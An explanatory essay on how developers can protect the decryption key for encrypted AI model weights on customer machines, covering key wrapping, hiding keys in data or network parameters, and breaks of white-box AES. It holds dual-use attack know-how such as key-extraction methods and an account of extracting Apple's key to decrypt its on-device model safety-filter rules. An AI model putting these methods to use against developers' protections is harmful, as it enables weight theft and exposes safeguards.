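# Storing the Secret Key for Encrypted Model Weights on Deployed Hardware

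## Why an encrypted model still needs a secret on the machine that runs it

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them in readable form can run the model without paying its developer, and can modify it, for instance by training away its refusals. Developers have therefore tended to keep the weights of their most valuable models on servers they control and sell access over a network. Some customers cannot send their data to such a server, so the model has to run on their own machines. Encryption protects the weights in transit, but the customer's machine needs the key to decrypt them, and its owner may be the person the developer wants to keep the weights from. Makers of DVDs, game consoles and pay-television cards have faced the same problem for decades.

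### A terabyte and 32 bytes

A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about one terabyte. Its developer might encrypt the weight file with a 32-byte (256-bit) key and send it to a bank's server. A phone or a car would get a much smaller model, but the arrangement is the same. The cipher is symmetric, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, and is usually AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. No published method of finding a 256-bit AES key is much better than trying the roughly 10^77 possible values, so an attacker who has the file but not the key cannot practically recover the weights.

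Someone can alter encrypted weights without being able to read them. In several common AES modes, flipping one bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, and the server would load the damaged model normally. Authenticated encryption detects such changes. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the encrypted data (16 bytes in the widely used AES-GCM mode), and the receiving machine recomputes it and rejects the data if the tags don't match. Without the key, nobody can make a valid tag for altered data.

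*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends Safetensors, a common file format for weights, by encrypting each tensor (each weight matrix) with its own random content key. The file stores each content key in encrypted form, next to the tag for its tensor. One master key encrypts all the content keys, which makes it a wrapping key (a key that encrypts other keys). The header, which contains names and shapes, stays readable so that ordinary software can navigate the file, and a digital signature protects it from tampering. The developer can then put the whole file on a public download site and send only the master key in secret.

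The first step of this chain, encrypting the weights, reduces what the developer must guard from a terabyte to a 32-byte content key. The second step, encrypting that key with a 32-byte wrapping key, still leaves 32 bytes to guard, but it has other benefits. With one wrapping key per device, a developer can send the same encrypted terabyte to everyone and add a small wrapped copy of the content key for each device. In AES-GCM each copy takes 60 bytes, so a million devices need 60 megabytes of wrapped keys. The developer can also change a wrapping key without encrypting the terabyte again, or stop issuing keys to a customer who has broken the contract.

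None of this removes the need for a secret. A third key could encrypt the wrapping key and a fourth could encrypt the third, but wherever the developer stops, one key, the root key, is left that no other key protects. Zhu and colleagues assume a trustworthy server that hands out keys, and they put the protection of that server and of key distribution out of scope. That is a fair limit for a file format, but it leaves open how to protect the root key, a problem that encryption cannot solve.

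### Where the chain can end

The root key can be based on a physical property of the device, such as a pattern of fuses the manufacturer has blown or tiny variations between chips. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* (2026), each Blackwell processor holds a private signing key that is fused in at the factory and that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to.

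A remote server can instead keep the content key and send it when the machine starts the model. The server must first identify the machine requesting the key. NVIDIA's design does this by attestation, in which the chip uses its fused key to sign a report on the machine's hardware and software. This arrangement therefore still depends partly on a secret in the chip. However, a stolen machine that has never started the model holds no content key, and the developer can refuse its next request for one.

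A person can also supply the root key at start-up, by typing a passphrase or inserting a smart card. This works well for a laptop disk, because the laptop's owner wants the secret kept. A shipped model is different, because the person typing the passphrase works for the customer. Cory Doctorow made this objection in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, saying that copy-protection systems "provide their attackers with ciphertext, the cipher and the key". A smart card that decrypts internally and never releases its key avoids this problem, but it is a chip with a key inside, so this is the physical case again. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, also warns in his textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* that some security chips merely check a password and then copy the disk's master key into main memory, where an attacker can read it.

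### Why the weights must be readable somewhere

A language model produces each word by multiplying a long list of numbers by one weight matrix after another. AES is designed to leave no usable arithmetic relation between a number and its encrypted form, so multiplying by encrypted weights gives meaningless results. With ordinary inference, something must therefore decrypt each weight before it reaches the processor's multipliers. A designer can choose whether this happens on the disk, in main memory, or inside the processor package.

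Homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it is too slow for large models. Zhu and colleagues report that fully encrypted inference with a model of about 100 million parameters takes several minutes per forward pass, the computation that yields one token of text. The terabyte model is 5,000 times larger, so one token would take more than a week if the time grew only in proportion to size.

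The machine therefore holds two secrets, the key and the decrypted weights. An attacker who can copy the weights out of memory doesn't need the key, but the key still needs separate attention because it is so small. Copying a terabyte of weights out of a building at one megabyte per second takes eleven and a half days, and someone may notice the transfer. The content key is short enough to write on a postcard, and the encrypted file it opens may already be on a public site.

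### Three attackers and three settings

Attackers on such a machine differ most in what access they have to it. A software attacker has administrator rights, whether granted or gained by breaking in, but never touches the hardware. NVIDIA notes in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* that models on a conventional computer sit unencrypted in memory, where administrators can read them. Trusted execution environments, processor features that encrypt a program's memory so the rest of the machine can't read it, exist mainly to stop this attacker.

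The bench attacker has the machine on a table, with a soldering iron, a logic analyser and perhaps a can of freezing spray. Their budget is likely to be hundreds or a few thousand dollars. Anderson describes a well-known example from 2008, when Alex Halderman and colleagues found that memory chips keep their contents for some seconds after losing power, and for longer when cold. They chilled the chips, restarted the computer with a tiny operating system and read out the encryption keys.

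A laboratory attacker opens the chip itself, dissolving the packaging with acid and imaging the circuit with microscopes. The attacker can then rewire the circuit with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at a scale of tens of nanometres. Such work used to suggest a government. In 1991, IBM's engineers classified attackers as "clever outsiders", "knowledgeable insiders" and "funded organizations", and reserved this work for the last and highest class. Anderson thinks the classification is dated because clever outsiders now rent the equipment. An ion beam workstation costs about a hundred dollars an hour, but people skilled enough to use it are scarce. Expertise and patience therefore separate laboratory attacks from bench attacks at least as much as money does.

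Which of the three a developer should expect depends on where the model runs.

On rented cloud machines, the cloud company owns the hardware and runs the software underneath the developer's program. The likely thief is a rogue administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, who would attack through software. A physical attack is possible, but the attacker would have to evade guards, logs and colleagues at a company that would lose a great deal if the theft came out.

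On the customer's own premises, the customer controls both the software and physical access to the hardware. The strongest models were once rarely deployed this way. According to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026), in December 2026 Amazon's cloud division was making models from Anthropic and OpenAI available inside customers' own data centres, for organisations that may not process sensitive information elsewhere. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the same pressure on AI laboratories and notes that once the weights leave the developer's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract. A hostile customer can mount bench attacks for as long as the equipment is on site, and a rich one can hire a laboratory. However, there are few on-premises customers, and the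 developer knows who they are.

The key is hardest to protect on consumer and edge devices such as phones, cars, cameras and robots. An attacker can buy one anonymously, along with spares to damage while practising. Many of these devices have to work without a network, so they can't fetch the key from a server at each start. The product's price also limits what the maker will spend on protection.

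### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire* in January 1883. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, by Gantmann and Akhawe, gives the famous second requirement in English as that the system must not demand secrecy and "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant secrecy of the material part of the system, its tables, codebooks and devices, and not of the key. He reasoned that an army that wants many officers to use a cipher must give them all the equipment, and the enemy may then capture a set in any battle. He condemned the French army's codebook on that ground alone.

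Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave the idea its modern form in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon called this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, but realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the system to be discovered eventually. He added that when an attacker does not know the system, that uncertainty can count as part of the key. For example, if an attacker does not know which of three ciphers a message uses, the choice of cipher is additional key to guess.

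The protection gained by hiding a key can be measured in bits. Suppose a developer hides the content key in one of a thousand equally likely places in a program. This adds about ten bits of uncertainty, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand, and an attacker who can test each place needs at most a thousand tries. A million hiding places would add about twenty bits, far fewer than the 256 bits of the key itself.

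The principle allows a secret design if the system would stay secure once the design became known. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, describes it in terms of what the designer should consider public. A chip maker can keep its circuit diagrams secret and still comply, as long as publishing them would not expose any keys. Kerckhoffs himself went further and wanted the method taught openly in military schools, even if neighbouring countries copied it, partly because officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes with their own.

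Keeping a design secret can delay attackers. Industry executives told Anderson that until about 1995 smart cards had relied on their small size, their obscure design and the rarity of chip-testing tools. This was enough while the cards were used in mobile phones, where a successful attacker could only charge calls to his own account. Then satellite broadcasters put the cards into television decoders, and when they encrypted *Star Trek* in 1993, students across Europe had a reason to look inside the cards. Valuable model weights would give people such a reason from the first day.

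Two parts of Kerckhoffs's and Shannon's papers fit a shipped model badly. Kerckhoffs's third requirement is that correspondents can change the key at will, a clause Gantmann and Akhawe think people forget too often. Kerckhoffs thought this ability essential but warned against counting on it during a long campaign. A key stored in fuses can't be changed unless the maker has left spare slots. The more serious problem is that Shannon's scheme assumes a receiver on the sender's side. A messenger brings the receiver the key, which is the only thing the receiver knows that the enemy doesn't. When a developer ships a model to a machine whose owner it distrusts, the enemy has the receiver's equipment. Following Kerckhoffs makes the model's secrecy depend entirely on a 32-byte key, but it doesn't keep that key from someone who holds the chip storing it.

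### Break once, run everywhere

In *Preventing Piracy While Preserving Privacy* (2005), Michael Rabin and Dennis Shasha used the phrase "break once, run everywhere" for a weakness of nearly all copy protection. If anyone obtains an unencrypted copy even once, by attacking the encryption, by attacking one user's device or through an insider's leak, that copy works everywhere, even if the protection on all the other devices is intact.

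*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a Microsoft paper by Biddle, England and colleagues, uses a similar phrase, "break once, break everywhere", to describe the spread of the method rather than the content. In the paper's terms, a system is weak if what an attacker learns from breaking one device also lets them break the others, and strong if it does not. The difference matters for weights because engineers can do something to limit the spread of the method, but much less to limit the spread of the content.

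Each bank card has its own key, so a thief who breaks one card can steal from only one account. Pay-television cards have often shared a single secret, and Anderson notes that one break let pirates make any number of counterfeits. Separate keys do not make the attack much harder to repeat. In *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), the assumed attacker finds where the key is stored on a practice chip, then reads the key from any other chip of the family, since all of them have the same layout. The attacker must still read each chip separately, which is usually enough to make attacks on bank cards unprofitable.

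Giving each device its own wrapping key is not enough to protect a model, because every device still decrypts the same weights. An attacker needs to break only one device, and can choose which one and when. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier concluded in his 2006 essay *Separating Data Ownership and Device Ownership* that such systems have to withstand the smartest, most motivated and best-funded attacker, because the average attacker can use what that one publishes. The risk also grows with the number of devices shipped. After a leak, the developer can protect the next model with a new key but cannot make the old weights secret again.

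A developer could change some weights slightly for each customer, so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Biddle and colleagues considered this kind of fingerprinting for films and music. They thought it sounder than the copy-control marks the industry was then proposing, but noted that a few users can destroy the fingerprint by averaging their copies together. The developer can also use a fingerprint only after a leak. How much it deters leaks depends on whether the developer can find and sue the source, which is plausible if the source is a bank with a contract but hopeless if it is a stranger who paid cash for a phone.

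The same paper's most pessimistic premise is that some users will end up with any widely distributed object in a form they can copy. This premise covers distribution to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and the paper excludes industrial and military secrets, which have few holders. A model installed in every new car is distributed much like a DVD, so the premise fits it better than it fits a model kept in ten guarded data centres, which is closer to an industrial secret.

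## Hiding the key among other data

The simplest way to get the root key to a customer's machine is to ship it with the software that uses it. This needs no special chip or server and works offline, but it relies on the customer not finding the 32-byte key among gigabytes of other data.

### Places to put 32 bytes

In the simplest version, a programmer writes the key into the source code as a constant. The compiler copies the 32-byte key unchanged into the program file, where anyone can look for it with a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions. An attacker can start by finding the AES code, which usually contains a well-known 256-byte table or uses the processor's dedicated AES instructions. Both are easy to recognise. Some code has to pass the key to the cipher, so the attacker traces that value back to where it is stored.

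Masking makes this a little harder. The program stores the key XORed with a second string, then repeats the XOR just before use to get the key back. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Splitting divides the key into three pieces, which the program keeps in different files. Two pieces are random, and the third is the XOR of the key with both. Nobody can learn anything about the key from fewer than three pieces. A developer can also add decoys, which are random 32-byte strings that the program loads and uses in cipher calls whose results it discards.

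Steganography means hiding a message inside data that has another purpose. In an uncompressed image, each pixel has one byte each for red, green and blue, and flipping the lowest bit of a byte changes the colour too little for anyone to see. A 256-bit key fits in the lowest bits of 86 pixels, a small corner of an app's icon.

Model weights have far more room for hidden data. A 32-bit weight has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and the last fraction bits barely affect its value. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments on ten kinds of model in which 19 to 27 of the 32 bits could change without hurting performance. In *GrayShield*, Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026) replaced low-order bits with malware in four language and vision models. Replacing up to 16 bits per weight had a negligible effect, and accuracy fell by less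 than one percentage point even when more were replaced. They also cite EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that put 36.9 megabytes of malware into an image classifier.

A key takes up only one low-order bit in each of 256 weights, so capacity matters less than it does for hiding malware. The program needs the key before it can read the encrypted weights, so the developer must hide it in something unencrypted, perhaps a small companion model. Altering the weights that hold the key can also destroy it. When Foundjem and colleagues overwrote the low-order bits, or rounded the weights to eight bits, the bits they then extracted matched the hidden data no more often than chance. Developers often round weights to save memory, so they would have to hide the key after the last rounding.

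### A key built into a working network

The key can also be part of a network's arithmetic. *Parameter-Resident Cryptographic Material as an Unscoped Surface for Post-Quantum Migration* (Campbell, 2026) builds the whole AES-128 cipher, including its 128-bit key, out of ordinary neural-network layers. The network takes a 16-byte message as 128 zeros and ones and outputs the encrypted message.

The construction uses ReLU, a function common in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. AES begins by XORing each message bit x with a key bit k. One network unit can do this by computing

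(1 − 2k)·x + k

which equals x when k is 0 and 1 − x when k is 1. The constant that a unit adds to its sum, called its bias, is therefore the key bit itself, and the first layer's 128 biases spell out the key. Later rounds of AES XOR several bits together, which amounts to asking whether their sum N is odd. For N from 0 to 3, the expression ReLU(N) − 2·ReLU(N−1) + 2·ReLU(N−2) − 2·ReLU(N−3) comes out as 0, 1, 0, 1. The full network has 30 layers and needs about 6.7 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a large language model. It matched a standard AES program on all 10,000 random pairs of keys and messages that Campbell tried.

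Campbell then ran two open-source scanners, Picklescan and ModelScan, on the network. Neither reported anything, though both flagged a deliberately malicious file as critical. ModelScan had skipped the Safetensors copy of the network. The clean results are weak evidence that the key is hard to find, because these tools look for code that runs when someone opens a model file and don't examine parameter values.

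Anyone who knows the scheme can read the key out of the biases. Finding the key without knowing the scheme requires statistical analysis of the weights, which Campbell calls hard in general, but his own network looks like an easy case. Its key-bearing biases are all exactly 0 or 1, and each one matches the signs of the weights beside it, a pattern ordinary training would not produce. A single small step of further training broke the cipher, but the pattern survived more than a hundred steps.

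Campbell worried about a supplier smuggling a key out of an organisation inside a published model. A developer hiding a key from a customer is worse off than that supplier, because the customer also has the software that uses the key. Even an attacker who can't read the parameters may be able to extract the key from a network with a key hidden in its parameters. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) recovered the key from the natural ReLU version of full AES-128 in every attempt by sending it inputs other than 0 and 1.

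Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, explained the attack in a talk titled *Deep Neural Cryptography*. A natural way to XOR an input bit x with a key bit k using ReLUs is to compute the distance between them. An attacker can set x to 0 and then nudge it slightly up and slightly down. If k is 0, both nudges increase the distance by the same amount. If k is 1, one nudge shortens the distance and the other lengthens it. The difference carries through to the final output, so the attacker learns the key one bit at a time. Shamir and his colleagues also found a provably secure repair that adds little overhead, which forces the output to zero for inputs too far from 0 or 1. The proof assumes that the attacker can't see the key, though, so the repair suits a network running on someone else's server better than one the attacker has downloaded.

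### Random data stands out

Shamir had studied hidden keys much earlier with Nicko van Someren of the British security company nCipher. In *Playing ‘Hide and Seek’ with Stored Keys* (1999), they observed that a good key is random, while most of the data around it is not. Machine code repeats a few instructions, text uses a few dozen characters, and tables contain many zeros.

An attacker can therefore slide a window along a file and count the different byte values in it at each position. A window of 64 random bytes contains 256 × (1 − (255/256)^64), or about 57, different values on average. Code and text usually contain far fewer, so the count rises where the window covers a key. Tech Monitor reported that the pair expected to scan a 40-gigabyte hard drive for a key in 40 minutes, or about 17 megabytes a second. A modern machine would be much faster.

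The test works best on long keys. RSA private keys are a hundred bytes or more, but a 32-byte AES key raises the measured randomness much less, and ordinary code sometimes looks similar. Software now also contains many compressed images and encrypted files, which look as random as any key. A developer could therefore hide the key in the encrypted weight file, where it would not stand out in the test.

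Surrounding the key with random data usually does not hide it in memory. Before encrypting anything, AES software typically expands a 32-byte key into 240 bytes of round keys. The first 32 bytes are the key itself, and a fixed rule determines each later byte from earlier ones. A scanner can check every position in memory for 240 bytes that obey the rule, which random data almost never does.

### What a search costs

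An attacker who can't tell the key from the surrounding data can still try every position. Suppose the key is stored in one piece at an unknown byte offset in one gibibyte (2^30 bytes) of data, so that it could start in about 2^30 places. For each place, the attacker takes the next 32 bytes as a key, decrypts the first block of the weight file and compares the result with the bytes such files normally start with. If eight of those bytes are predictable, a wrong key passes with probability 2^−64, so false matches are very unlikely.

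At 10^8 trials a second, a plausible speed for one good computer, the search takes about ten seconds. Searching one tebibyte (2^40 bytes), roughly the size of the whole encrypted model, takes about three hours. Guessing the 256-bit key directly at the same speed would take more than 10^61 years.

Masking or splitting the key makes it take longer to find, sometimes much longer. The table gives the time to try every possibility at 10^8 trials a second, except in the last two rows, which assume 10^6 because each trial involves gathering 256 scattered bits.

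| How the developer hides the key | Possibilities | Time to try all |
|---|---|---|
| Whole, in 1 GiB | 2^30 | 11 seconds |
| Whole, in 1 TiB | 2^40 | 3 hours |
| XORed with one repeated unknown byte, in 1 GiB | 2^38 | 46 minutes |
| Two XOR pieces at unrelated offsets, in 1 GiB | 2^59 | 180 years |
| Bits scattered by a 128-bit seed the attacker lacks | 2^128 | 10^25 years |
| Bits scattered by a 128-bit seed stored whole in 1 GiB | 2^30 | 18 minutes |

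A competent attacker would find the pieces by reading the program's code instead of searching blindly. The program has to find the pieces itself, so its code contains their locations, and reading it takes days or weeks regardless of how long a blind search would take. A blind search for two pieces would take 180 years on one machine or about two months on a thousand, and three or four pieces would make it infeasible.

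### The seed is another key

Suppose the developer scatters the 256 key bits one by one through a terabyte of data. Storing their positions would take more than a kilobyte, so the program instead generates the positions by feeding a random 128-bit seed to a pseudorandom generator, then collects the bits. An attacker without the seed faces 2^128 possibilities, so this protects the key as well as strong encryption would.

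Hiding the key with a seed is more or less encryption, with the seed as the wrapping key, and the program has to have the seed. If the program file contains the seed's 16 bytes, the attacker can search for them as before, though each trial takes longer. Hiding the seed with a second seed only repeats the problem. Computing the seed from something on the machine, such as a serial number or the hash of a file, doesn't help either, because the attacker can read how the program does this and repeat the computation.

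The seed is safe if it comes from somewhere the attacker can't access, such as a server or a chip from which it can't be extracted. But then the developer could use the seed to encrypt the content key directly, and the scattering would add no security.

### What steganography can prove

Steganography has a rigorous theory, whose results may seem to offer a better way to hide the key. The usual setting is a problem Gustavus Simmons described in 1983, in which two prison inmates plan an escape by letter. A warden reads every letter and will lock them up separately on any sign of a secret message. Encryption would hide the plan but reveal that the inmates were sending secret messages.

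Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test between ordinary messages and messages with something hidden in them. The measure of security is the relative entropy D between the two distributions:

D = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P(x) is the probability of message x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability when messages carry hidden data. If D is zero, the warden can only guess. More generally, a warden who never raises a false alarm must miss hidden data with probability at least 2^−D.

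Suppose the low-order bits in some carrier are independent and 60% of them are ones. A random key has 50% ones on average, which contributes about 0.029 bits of relative entropy per key bit, or 7.4 bits for all 256. If the warden knows which 256 bits to look at, the guaranteed minimum chance of missing the key falls to 2^−7.4, about 0.6%. If the carrier's low-order bits are fair coin flips, the relative entropy is zero and the warden cannot detect the key.

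*Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, limits the warden to a realistic amount of computation. The warden can sample ordinary messages at will and is then given a stream that may carry hidden data. A system is secure if no warden within that limit is noticeably more likely to report hidden data when the stream carries it than when it doesn't.

In Hopper and colleagues' simplest construction, the sender and receiver share a secret key and a counter. For each hidden bit, the sender draws ordinary messages, such as emails, until a keyed function of the message and the counter gives the right bit, which takes about two drafts on average. The receiver applies the same function to each email that arrives. Leaving aside error correction, a 256-bit content key would take 256 emails and about 512 drafts. Anyone who could spot the hidden data could also tell the keyed function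 from a truly random one, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for good functions. Hopper and colleagues warn that the proof needs a perfect source of ordinary messages, which a human writing emails may not be.

The proof also requires the shared key, and Cachin's sender and receiver share one too. This works well for the prisoners, who agree on one short key before their arrest and can then hide many messages. With a shipped model, the receiver is a program on the customer's machine, so the warden has the receiver's copy of the key, and the theorems don't cover that case.

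### Watching the program use the key

Steganography hides the existence of a message, but a customer who has an encrypted model and a program that runs it can infer that there must be a key somewhere.

The customer can also get the key without searching for it. A debugger, which pauses a running program and displays its memory, can stop the program just as it passes the key to the cipher. By then the program has combined the scattered pieces, removed the masks and skipped the decoys.

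Something similar happened to Apple, which encrypts the filter rules that restrict what its on-device language models may output. According to SourcePulse's *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, which summarises a public code repository, the project's tools attach Apple's own debugger to the system process that uses the rules and take the key from it. A short script then decrypts the files. By the end of June 2025, decrypted copies were publicly available online, so people could read the rules without extracting the key themselves.

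Apple's protection for app developers' models has held up better in at least one attempt to extract the key. Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on phones, can encrypt a model with AES-128. The app fetches the key from Apple's server at first launch, and FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the download and decryption in heavily obfuscated code (code deliberately made hard to follow). Pastuszak (2026), in *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, worked out the file format down to an 80-byte block of padding but could not get the key. He could still run the model on inputs of his choice by attaching a debugger to the running app and calling its prediction functions directly.

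Pastuszak could run the model, but only through the app, and he could not modify it or take it elsewhere. He doesn't report trying to copy the decrypted weights from memory, which would have made the key unnecessary. His failure to find the key in one investigation is mild evidence that obfuscation makes keys harder to find, but it isn't evidence about what a better-funded team would achieve.

Developers can defend against debuggers in two main ways. They can make the decryption code hard to observe, which is the aim of white-box cryptography, or move decryption somewhere a debugger can't reach. Some schemes also shuffle the weights in GPU memory, but then the shuffle order must be kept secret too.

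### Concealment on top of something stronger

A developer with a sound design still has reason to keep its details private, because concealment takes little work to add and can slow an attacker down. If a new model makes the old one nearly worthless after six months, delaying a thief by two months protects the old model for a third of its valuable life. Hiding the key also defeats attackers who aren't targeting this product in particular. Malware that searches standard places on thousands of machines will miss a key stored somewhere unusual, and attackers may not bother to adapt it.

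Decoys can reveal that someone has taken a program apart. A developer might leave a fake login for its key server in the program and watch for attempts to use it. This works only if the attacker contacts the server. Someone with the encrypted file can test a decoy content key offline and discard it when it fails, without alerting the developer.

The developer can also move the key with every release, so that a script written to extract it from an earlier release stops working. This helps a broadcaster, because a football match is worth little by the time pirates have found the key again. It helps much less with model weights, because a customer who kept an old copy of the software and the encrypted file can take as long as they like to find the key. Frequent changes protect only later models, and only if each new layout differs enough that the attacker has to start again.

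However, nobody can measure these benefits. A blind search for a 256-bit key takes a defined amount of work, and cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts. The work of finding a hidden key depends on the attacker's skill and patience, and on whether someone they know has seen something similar. If a developer hires a team to attack the product and the team succeeds in three weeks, the protection lasts at most three weeks against similar attackers. If the team fails, another may still succeed in a day.

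Hiding the key also tends to fail on every device at once, because after one person explains the method, others can use it to find the key on any device that hides it the same way. Giving each device a different layout forces an attacker to analyse each copy separately, though a good script may do this automatically.

Both arguments seem right to the extent that their assumptions hold. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests a simple test, which is to ask what would be lost if a full description of the hiding method were published. If a protected chip or a remote server would still guard the root key, so that only a few weeks of delay would be lost, concealment is a useful extra. But if publication would expose the weights, concealment is the only real protection, however the documentation describes it.

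Hiding the key is also more useful in a rented data centre than on a phone. In a data centre, a thief has to get past logs and colleagues, so an unusual layout slows the thief down and someone may notice, and a tripwire has a fair chance of going off. A phone's owner can work offline for as long as they like. Hiding the key in the phone's software may be enough to deter casual copying of a small model that the developer replaces every few months, but relying on it would be reckless for weights that will still be valuable in two years.

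## Hiding the key mathematically: white-box ciphers, program obfuscation and computing on encrypted weights

A debugger can find a hidden key because an ordinary program has to pass the whole key to the cipher at some point. In white-box cryptography, the developer tries to avoid this by rewriting the cipher for one fixed key, so that the key is mixed into the code and its bytes never appear together in memory.

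Chow, Eisen and colleagues at Cloakware, a Canadian software protection company, defined the white-box setting in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002). The attacker has full privileges on the machine, can watch every step while the program uses the key, and can read or change any part of the program. This attacker can read internal values directly, whereas smart-card attackers have to infer them from the chip's power consumption.

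### Turning AES into tables

Most white-box research uses AES-128, the version with a 16-byte key. It processes 16 bytes at a time in ten rounds. Each round XORs every byte with a key byte, replaces the result using a fixed public table called the S-box, and then mixes the bytes together. With a fixed key, the developer can work out the first two steps in advance and store them as one table:

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)

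where k is the key byte, S is the S-box and ⊕ is XOR. Ten rounds of 16 bytes need 160 such tables of 256 bytes each. The key bytes no longer appear anywhere, but this gives no security yet. The table's first entry is S(k), and anyone can look that up backwards in the public S-box.

Chow and colleagues therefore wrap each table in secret random permutations, which they call encodings. Suppose a table U takes its input from T. The developer picks a random permutation G, replaces T with a table that looks up and then scrambles (G∘T), and replaces U with one that unscrambles and then looks up (U∘G⁻¹). The two permutations cancel:

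(U∘G⁻¹) ∘ (G∘T) = U∘T

If the true output of T is 5 and G turns 5 into 12, memory holds 12, and row 12 of the next table contains the entry that was in row 5. The program never applies G or its inverse as a separate step, so a debugger shows only scrambled values. An attacker can't learn anything about the key byte from one table wrapped in a fully random permutation of bytes, because for every other key byte some permutation would give the same table.

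A table that XORs two encoded bytes needs 65,536 entries, so Chow and colleagues encode half-bytes, which need only 256. Each encoding is one of about 2 × 10^13 permutations of a half-byte's 16 values. They also multiply the data by random matrices of zeros and ones, which spread each bit across one byte or four, and later tables undo the multiplication. The cipher takes up 770,048 bytes and makes 3,104 lookups per block, compared with 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations for an ordinary table-based AES.

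A terabyte of weights contains 62.5 billion blocks. At a billion lookups a second per core, decrypting it would take 54 hours on one core and just under an hour on 64. A two-gigabyte model on a phone would take about six and a half minutes on one core. The whole weight file has to go through this slow white-box code. Using the code only to unwrap a content key, as Chow and colleagues suggested, would mean processing just a few blocks, but it would leave the content key in memory for the attacker to copy.

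They didn't expect the design to last. They conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists. They also estimated that about 2^48 combinations of encodings could have produced any one of their weakest tables, which a 1 GHz processor could try in about three days. That seemed enough for a film or a book whose key changed regularly, but model weights stay under one key for as long as the file exists.

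### How the encodings came off

*Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi, presented in 2004 and published in 2005) describes an attack that recovers the full key in fewer than 2^30 steps, far fewer than 2^48. That is about a billion steps, which a PC can do in minutes.

They stopped studying single tables and treated part of a whole round as a box, with four encoded bytes going in and four coming out. An attacker can fix three of the inputs, vary the first and record one output byte. The result has the form

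f(x) = Q( α·T(P(x)) ⊕ β )

Here P and Q are the unknown input and output encodings, α is a constant from the public AES design, and β depends on the three fixed bytes. Changing one of the fixed bytes changes only β. If the attacker runs one such function backwards and then another forwards, P, T and α all cancel, leaving

y → Q( Q⁻¹(y) ⊕ β′ )

where β′ is the XOR of the two constants. This removes the encoding, XORs a constant and puts the encoding back. By running through all 256 values of one fixed byte, the attacker gets 256 of these functions. Composing two of them XORs their constants, and this pattern determines Q except for a linear scramble and an added constant.

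The encodings must cancel between rounds for the tables to compute AES correctly, so knowing Q for one round also gives the input encoding of the next. The attackers then use linear algebra and the public mixing coefficients of AES to remove what remains of the encodings. Three consecutive rounds are enough to recover the key.

Later designs did no better. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) lists one that added deliberate disturbances to the cipher and was broken in 2010 in about 2^17 steps, and another from 2009 that was broken in 2012 in 2^32 steps. Other researchers reduced the work of breaking the original design to 2^22 steps.

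### An attack that needs no knowledge of the design

All these attackers knew how the tables were laid out. Companies that sell white-box software keep the layout secret, so an attacker first has to reverse-engineer the program, which can take an expert weeks. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe differential computation analysis, a method first published in 2016 that skips most of this work. It adapts a technique for reading smart-card keys from power measurements.

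The attacker runs the program on many random inputs and records the memory addresses it uses or the bytes it reads and writes. For each of the 256 possible values of the first key byte, the attacker calculates one bit of S(x ⊕ k) for every run and sorts the recordings into two piles by that bit. The attacker then averages each pile position by position and subtracts one average from the other. A wrong guess sorts the runs more or less at random, so the averages nearly match. With the right guess, they usually differ sharply at some position where the program handled an encoded form of that bit, because half-byte encodings disguise the value but leave it correlated with the original.

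One public challenge, a white-box version of the older cipher DES, went unsolved for five years until two people solved it independently in 2012. The new method extracted its key from 65 recordings in less than an hour, including the download. The method needed 16 recordings for an AES program without internal encodings and about 500 for a more recent academic AES design. Those 500 took 200 seconds to collect on a laptop and less than 30 seconds to analyse.

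The attacker must know either the cipher's inputs or its outputs. Chow and colleagues had proposed hiding both with external encodings, which are secret scrambles that another part of the system applies and removes. The attack failed on one 2013 challenge that used them, and the key was recovered only after a long manual analysis. External encodings are harder to use for encrypted weights. In AES-GCM, the cipher's inputs are counter values that anyone with the file can work out, so encoding them means replacing the standard cipher with a private variant whose extra scrambling is also in the customer's software.

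Alpirez Bock and colleagues tested only public, non-commercial programs. Their results provide little direct evidence of how long a commercial product would last, but they undermine the main argument for buying one, which was the labour an attacker would need to reverse-engineer it.

### Four public contests

The WhibOx contests came close to testing the commercial approach. Designers submitted C programs that each contained a hidden key, and they could remain anonymous and did not have to explain their methods. Attackers downloaded the code and tried to extract the key.

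| Year | Algorithm | Entries | How long the best entries lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES-128 | 94 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES-128 | 27 | Three outlasted the contest, then fell |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | Two days at most |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Almost five days |

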